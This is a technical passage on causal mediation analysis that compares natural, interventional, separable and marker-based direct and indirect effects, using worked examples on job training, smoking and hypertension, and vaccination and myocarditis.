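Y = βA + λL + γM + ε_Y

Changing A from 0 to 1 then adds β along A → Y, αγ along A → M → Y, θλ along A → L → Y and θκγ along A → L → M → Y. If the errors are independent, the analyst can estimate every coefficient by regression and report all four effects. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their criterion. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that if the errors are also normally distributed, the data identify the outcome's whole distribution, not just its average, for any assignment of treatment values to paths.

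Linearity works because it makes everyone's L rise by exactly θ, which fixes the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1). It also rules out any interaction between L and M, which alone would be enough for the average natural effects. If E[Y | a, l, m] is the sum of a term in a and m and a term in a and l, then E[Y(1, M(0))] requires only the separate distributions of M(0) and L(1), not their joint distribution. Researchers can check for the interaction in their data. In the training example they would find one, because the certificate adds 0.4 to the probability of employment for confident people and 0.2 for others.

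A different remedy keeps the interaction and makes an assumption about L. In 2010, Robins and Richardson showed that natural effects become identifiable if L(0) and L(1) are independent, or if one determines the other. Independence is hard to believe for most human characteristics, since it would mean that people who are confident without the course are no more likely than others to be confident after it. Rank preservation, which means that the treatment never changes how people rank on L, is usually more plausible. Someone whose confidence would be at the 30th percentile if no one took the course would also be at the 30th percentile if everyone took it. The analyst can then work out L(1) as a function of L(0) from their separate distributions.

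For a yes-or-no variable, the corresponding assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the course never makes a confident person lose confidence. Under this assumption, all 40% who would be confident without the course would also be confident with it. The natural direct effect is then 0.108 and the effect along A → L → M → Y is 0.04, each at the top of its range.

In the coin example, we would calculate a natural direct effect of zero under the same assumption, even if the treatment flipped everybody's L and the true effect was −0.40. The training course could also violate the assumption by encouraging most people but demoralising those who struggle with the material. A trial that found an overall rise in confidence would not rule this out.

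## Direct and indirect effects defined without cross-world quantities

Because no trial of A and M can measure natural effects directly, some researchers have defined direct and indirect effects that an experiment could in principle measure. One approach assigns mediator values at random, and another divides the treatment into components.

### Interventional effects

A lottery for certificates cannot reveal Y(1, M(0)), but interventional effects take the result of such a lottery as the quantity of interest. Let G(a') be a random draw from the distribution of M(a') among people with the same baseline covariates. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins defined two effects:

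- The interventional direct effect is E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].
- The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

If everyone in the job-training model enrolled and a lottery within each motivation group gave 30% of people a certificate, employment would be 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.47. The mediation formula gives the same figure, so the interventional effects are 0.16 and 0.20. This calculation does not require cross-world independence, because the lottery makes G(0) independent of everything else about a person. In the variation with partner employers, the natural effects were 0.19 and 0.17, but the interventional effects are still 0.16 and 0.20.

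Interventional effects also remain identifiable when the treatment affects a measured common cause, L, of the mediator and outcome:

E[Y(a, G(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | a, l, m, c] P(l | a, c) P(m | a', c) P(c)

In the formula, L follows its distribution under a, and M follows its distribution under a'. The formula doesn't require both L(0) and L(1) for the same person, but it does require that L is measured, that there is no other confounding, and that every mediator value occurs at every level of L.

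In the version of the training example where the course affects confidence, the formula gives:

| Enrolment | Certificates | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Random 80% | 0.638 |
| Everyone | Random 30% | 0.458 |
| Nobody | Random 30% | 0.334 |

The direct effect is 0.124 and the indirect effect is 0.180. They add up to 0.304, but the programme's total effect is 0.296. The difference arises because confident people are more likely to earn certificates and also benefit more from them. A lottery breaks this link, which lowers employment from 0.654 to 0.638 if everyone enrols and from 0.358 to 0.334 if nobody does. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) calls the sum of the two interventional effects the "overall effect", to distinguish it from the total effect.

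In this example, the natural direct effect must lie between 0.088 and 0.108 and the natural indirect effect between 0.188 and 0.208. Both interventional effects fall outside these ranges, so they are not approximations to the natural effects. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) notes that natural and interventional effects coincide if L and M do not interact. Here that would mean a certificate helped confident and unconfident people equally.

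An unmeasured confounder L still causes bias. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean panel data, estimates interventional effects without data on disease severity or treatment intensity, either of which could be such a confounder. The study acknowledges that the effects remain well defined but that the analysis does not adjust for these variables.

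### Miles's objection

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Consider a population with two equal groups. In the first, treatment gives people the mediator, so M(a) = a, but their outcome is always 0. In the second, M is 0 with or without treatment, but Y would be 1 if M were set to 1. The natural indirect effect is therefore zero for every person.

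If everyone received the treatment, half the population would have M = 1. Drawing each person's M at random from that distribution sets M = 1 for half of each group, including half of the people whose outcome responds to M, so the average outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without treatment, nobody would have M = 1, and drawing from that distribution gives an average outcome of 0. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25.

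The draw in this example ignores which group people belong to. If researchers recorded the group before treatment and drew mediator values within it, the effect would be zero. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the definition of an interventional effect depends on the covariates used for the draw. Miles agrees that the objection disappears if the analyst can include the grouping variable in C, but the analyst cannot do this if the treatment affects that variable.

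For example, suppose researchers observe the groups only through L, which equals A in the first group and 1 − A in the second. No data can show that comparing L with A reveals a fixed trait, because nobody observes L(0) and L(1) for the same person. Suppose also that chance reverses M for 10% of people, with or without treatment, so that every combination of L and M occurs. The share with M = 1 is then 0.5 with treatment and 0.1 without. Setting M to 1 rather than 0 for everyone would raise the average outcome by 0.5, so the formula with L gives an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though the treatment changes nobody's outcome through M.

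For a yes-or-no mediator, the size of the discrepancy within each covariate group is a covariance:

natural indirect effect − interventional indirect effect = Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

The two effects are equal if the mediator affects the outcome equally, on average, in people whose mediator responds more to treatment and in those whose mediator responds less. In the original two-group example, the treatment changes the mediator only in the group that the mediator cannot help, so the covariance between the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome is −0.25.

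VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this kind of example in 2017, arguing that it would be extremely unusual for the people whose mediator responds to treatment to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that an analyst who relies on some overlap is adding an assumption, and that overlap does not guarantee the right sign. Suppose each of the two groups makes up 45% of the population, and the remaining 10% have M(a) = a and Y(m) = 1 − m. The treatment harms this 10% through the mediator and affects nobody else through it, so the natural indirect effect is −0.10. If the mediator is drawn without regard to group, the interventional effect is 0.55 × (0.45 − 0.10), or about +0.19.

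### The policy defence and later replies

A stronger defence is that interventional effects answer a different question. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, distinguish explaining a total effect from predicting the result of a hypothetical intervention. In the two-group example, a lottery that gave the mediator to half the population would raise the average outcome by 0.25. Anyone planning such a lottery would want to know this, even though it doesn't explain how the treatment works.

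Miles accepts this interpretation, which is particularly useful in research on disparities. If A is race, researchers may not want to define an effect of changing it, but they can ask how much a gap would narrow if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of the mediator as an advantaged one. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) likewise describes the interventional effect as more relevant to policy than the natural one when the mediator is discrimination and the treatment is race, which nobody can manipulate.

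The defence works only if someone might carry out the intervention. Nabi and Benkeser remark that doctors will rarely assign patients a randomly drawn mediator value. Miles returns to the Nigerian HIV study, which compared two drug regimens with adherence as the mediator. The estimated indirect effect on the risk of treatment failure was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. Even if this estimate were exactly right, it would describe what happens when patients on one regimen are forced to follow randomly drawn levels of adherence. Without further assumptions, it would not be evidence that the regimen affects treatment failure through adherence in any patient.

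Later researchers have largely accepted the objection. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), which studies the gender pay gap in western Germany, says that Miles's results cast doubt on whether the approach makes mediation analysis easier. Under either of two assumptions that would remove the problem, the natural indirect effect has the same formula as the interventional one, which therefore offers no practical advantage. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) still uses interventional effects but presents them as the potential value of hypothetical interventions on the mediator.

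Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, correct one of Miles's results. He had stated that the interventional formula with L gives the natural indirect effect if A and M do not interact on average among people with the same M(0) and C. Chen and Lin report a counterexample. The example in which L equals A or 1 − A is also a counterexample, because A and M do not interact for anyone in it, but the natural indirect effect is 0 and the interventional effect is 0.20. Under the no-interaction assumption, Chen and Lin instead obtain the natural indirect effect by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect, which correctly gives 0 − 0 = 0 in this example.

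Another recent proposal randomises L instead of M. A path-specific effect would require both L(0) and L(1) for the same person, so *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) replaces one of them with a random counterpart called a "recanting twin". The resulting decomposition includes a separate term that measures how much L confounds the mediator and outcome. This term is zero if L does not confound them.

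### Separable effects and the nicotine-free cigarette

Pearl's argument for natural effects relied on examples such as a drug reformulated so that it no longer causes headaches. Robins and colleagues observe that in such examples the manufacturer changes the treatment and never intervenes on the mediator. In 2010, Robins and Richardson based a new definition of direct and indirect effects on such changes. Suppose the treatment has two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator M and another that affects it only by other routes. The separable indirect effect is the effect of the first component, and the separable direct effect is the effect of the second.

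Their example is a trial in which one group of smokers quits and the other continues. A is smoking, M is hypertension (high blood pressure) and Y is a later heart attack. Nicotine (N) and the other substances in cigarettes (O) are the two components. The trial contains only people who receive both or neither, but researchers want to predict the heart-attack rate if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. With some illustrative figures, the prediction takes four steps:

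1. Assume that nicotine affects heart attacks only through hypertension, that the other substances do not affect hypertension, and that hypertension and heart attacks share no unmeasured causes.
2. Take the hypertension rate from people who quit, because they get no nicotine either. Here it is 20%.
3. Take the heart-attack rates from people who continue smoking, because they still inhale the other substances. Here they are 10% with hypertension and 5% without.
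4. Combine them: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%.

The same method predicts the result of taking nicotine alone:

| Product | Hypertension | Heart attacks with hypertension | Heart attacks without | Heart attacks overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cigarettes (N=1, O=1) | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7.0% | Observed |
| None (N=0, O=0) | 20% | 6% | 2% | 2.8% | Observed |
| Nicotine-free cigarettes (N=0, O=1) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% | Predicted |
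| Nicotine alone (N=1, O=0) | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% | Predicted |

The separable direct effect is 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 percentage points, and the separable indirect effect is 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0. They add up to the total effect of 4.2 points. The calculation uses the mediation formula, but Y(N=0, O=1) is an outcome in a single world, which could exist once nicotine-free cigarettes were on sale.

A future trial could therefore test the prediction. If 30% of people smoking nicotine-free cigarettes developed hypertension, the other substances must affect blood pressure. If the hypertension rate was 20% as predicted but 12% of those with hypertension had heart attacks, either nicotine affects the heart by another route or a hidden factor affects both conditions. For example, people who develop hypertension without nicotine might be less healthy than those who develop it with nicotine. The two conditions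 that such a trial checks are called the dismissible component conditions:

- The mediator's distribution does not depend on the component that acts outside it.
- Among people with the same mediator value, the outcome's distribution does not depend on the component that acts through it.

The same approach could detect the cross-world confounding in the partner-employer variation, even though no trial of courses and certificates could. Suppose exam preparation is the component that acts through the certificate. If the ministry ran the course without exam preparation, the mediation formula would predict an employment rate of 75% among people with certificates, but the actual rate would be 85%, because everyone who passed would be good at studying alone.

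### Whether the treatment really has two components

*Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) describes the method's assumptions about components as most plausible when researchers can physically divide the treatment. Even then, the components together must do everything the original treatment did. A six-arm trial could check this by adding the two original arms to the four combinations of components. If cigarettes reassembled from N and O caused fewer heart attacks than ordinary cigarettes, the split would have left something out.

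*Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) divides one exposure into two natural components, surgery and anaesthesia. Children who have surgery also receive anaesthesia, so an ordinary comparison cannot separate their effects on later developmental and behavioural disorders. It is hard to find intermediate variables that transmit the whole effect of one component and are unaffected by the other. Including more intermediate variables makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

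Other divisions are more doubtful. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) studies how chronic pain affects mortality through opioid prescriptions, and treats the perception of a patient's pain as the component that acts through prescribing. This division fails if perceived pain affects mortality in some other way, such as by leading a doctor to order tests that find another disease. It also fails if pain affects prescribing without changing how anyone perceives it.

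An analyst can always invent two variables, give both the same value as A and draw the required graph. Robins and colleagues point out that the independences between such variables and the data hold automatically, so they are not evidence for the causal assumptions. The split is meaningful only if someone can say what it would mean to change one component without the other. Researchers need to identify only one component, however. If they can remove nicotine, the rest of smoking can serve as the other component.

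Separable effects are especially useful when intervening on the mediator makes little sense. As Breum and colleagues note, Mats Stensrud and colleagues introduced the name in work on competing events, such as a death that prevents the disease under study. A controlled direct effect would require preventing all such deaths, whereas a separable effect requires only a change to the treatment.

### Components when the treatment affects a confounder

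If the treatment affects L, the analyst must also decide which component does so. In the training example with confidence, the possible answers lead to different predictions about a course without exam preparation:

| Part of the course that builds confidence | Employment without exam preparation | Separable direct effect | Separable indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam preparation | 0.458 | 0.100 | 0.196 |
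| The rest of the course | 0.546 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Both | Not identifiable | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |

In the last row, confidence is a recanting witness. The data cannot show which row is correct, but a trial of the course without exam preparation could help. In that trial, confidence would fall to 40% if exam preparation is the only part of the course that raises it, and stay at 80% if only the rest of the course does. Alternatively, the course may have a third component that affects only confidence.

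Chen and Lin divide prenatal care in this way, with smoking as L, pre-eclampsia as the mediator and preterm birth as the outcome. They reinterpret earlier estimates to mean that smoking management and health education would reduce the odds of preterm birth by 0.7%, that pre-eclampsia prevention would raise them by 0.06% (not statistically significant), and that the remaining care would reduce them by 54.3%. Although the three kinds of care are easy to imagine separately, the treatment variable recorded only whether care was adequate, so these figures are predictions for a trial that offers each one on its own.

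Chen and Lin also argue that Miles's objection still applies in part to separable effects. Experiments can test whether a component has, on average, an effect it is assumed not to have, but not whether such effects cancel across individuals. If they do cancel, the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even though nobody's outcome changes through the mediator. If each component acts only by its permitted route in every individual, the separable and natural effects are equal, but no experiment can confirm that this condition holds. This limits what a separable effect reveals about mechanisms, but it doesn't matter to a manufacturer who only wants to know how many heart attacks a nicotine-free cigarette would cause.

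### Susceptibility markers

The susceptibility marker, S, which Nabi and Benkeser illustrate with water chlorination, lets them keep the natural effects but express them without nested counterfactuals. Another of their examples is a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which A is vaccination, M is infection and Y is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can follow either vaccination or infection. S is 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection if they were unvaccinated. As with the water, S equals M(0) only if people with S = 0 never become infected and unvaccinated people with S = 1 always do. In symbols, the mixture of controlled outcomes is

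E[Y(a, M(0))] = P(S=1) E[Y(a, 1) | S=1] + P(S=0) E[Y(a, 0) | S=0]

The natural direct effect is therefore a weighted average of two controlled direct effects, the one with infection among people with S = 1 and the one without infection among everyone else. The natural indirect effect comes entirely from people with S = 1 whose infection the vaccine prevents.

Suppose that 20% of people have S = 1 and the vaccine prevents three-quarters of their infections. Suppose also that vaccination causes 2 cases of myocarditis per 100,000 people, whether or not they become infected, and that infection raises the risk by 16 per 100,000. The direct effect is 2 extra cases per 100,000. The indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.75 × 16 = 2.4 fewer cases per 100,000, so vaccination prevents 0.4 cases per 100,000 overall. Among people with S = 0, the total effect is 2 extra cases per 100,000, because there are no infections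 for the vaccine to prevent.

Calculating these effects from data requires further assumptions. Vaccination must be independent of S given the covariates, and there must be no unmeasured confounding among people with the same S. S must also be independent of the outcome given A, M and the covariates. These assumptions lead to the mediation formula, which researchers can use without observing S. If they did observe S, they could test some of the assumptions.

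The treatment must never cause the mediator, so an analyst of the training programme would have to define the mediator as lacking a certificate and assume that the course never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have passed. The direct effect is then 0.16, as before. In the partner-employer variation, the mixture correctly gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19, but the mediation formula still gives 0.16. The assumption about S and the outcome fails in this variation. Among participants with certificates, 85% of those who would have passed without the course have jobs, compared with 69% of the others. A researcher who had recorded S would see this difference.

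Even for the vaccine, a perfect marker would have to predict whom each person will meet during the trial. If vaccinated people took more risks, some with S = 0 might become infected as a result, and S would no longer meet the conditions.

### Comparing the effects

If their assumptions hold, the natural, interventional and separable direct effects are all 0.16 in the job-training model, and the corresponding indirect effects are all 0.20. The marker approach gives the same figures. Since the same formula produces all of them, an analyst has to state which effect a published figure represents. All the effects in the table, including the controlled direct effect, also require consistency and positivity.

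| Effect | Question in the training example | Main assumptions | Do the parts add up to the total effect? | Experiment that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | What would enrolment achieve if everyone had the same certificate status? | No unmeasured A–Y or M–Y confounding; a measured L is allowed | No; it has no indirect counterpart | Randomise enrolment and certificates |
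| Natural | How much of the effect comes from the course changing each person's own certificate status? | No unmeasured confounding, no L affected by treatment, and cross-world independence | Yes | None using A and M, unless the same unit can be run twice from the same state |
| Interventional | What would happen if a lottery changed how common certificates are? | No unmeasured confounding; a measured L is allowed | Yes without L; otherwise they add up to the overall effect, which may differ | Randomise enrolment, then assign certificates by lottery at the rates found in an earlier trial |
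| Separable | What would the course achieve without its exam preparation? | One component acts only through M and the other only outside it; no unmeasured confounding | Yes | Run a four-arm trial of the two components |
| Natural, using a marker | What would enrolment achieve if people kept the certificate status that a baseline marker predicts for them without the course? | The marker equals M(0) and is unrelated to Y given A, M and C; no unmeasured confounding | Yes | Record the marker, then randomise enrolment and certificates |
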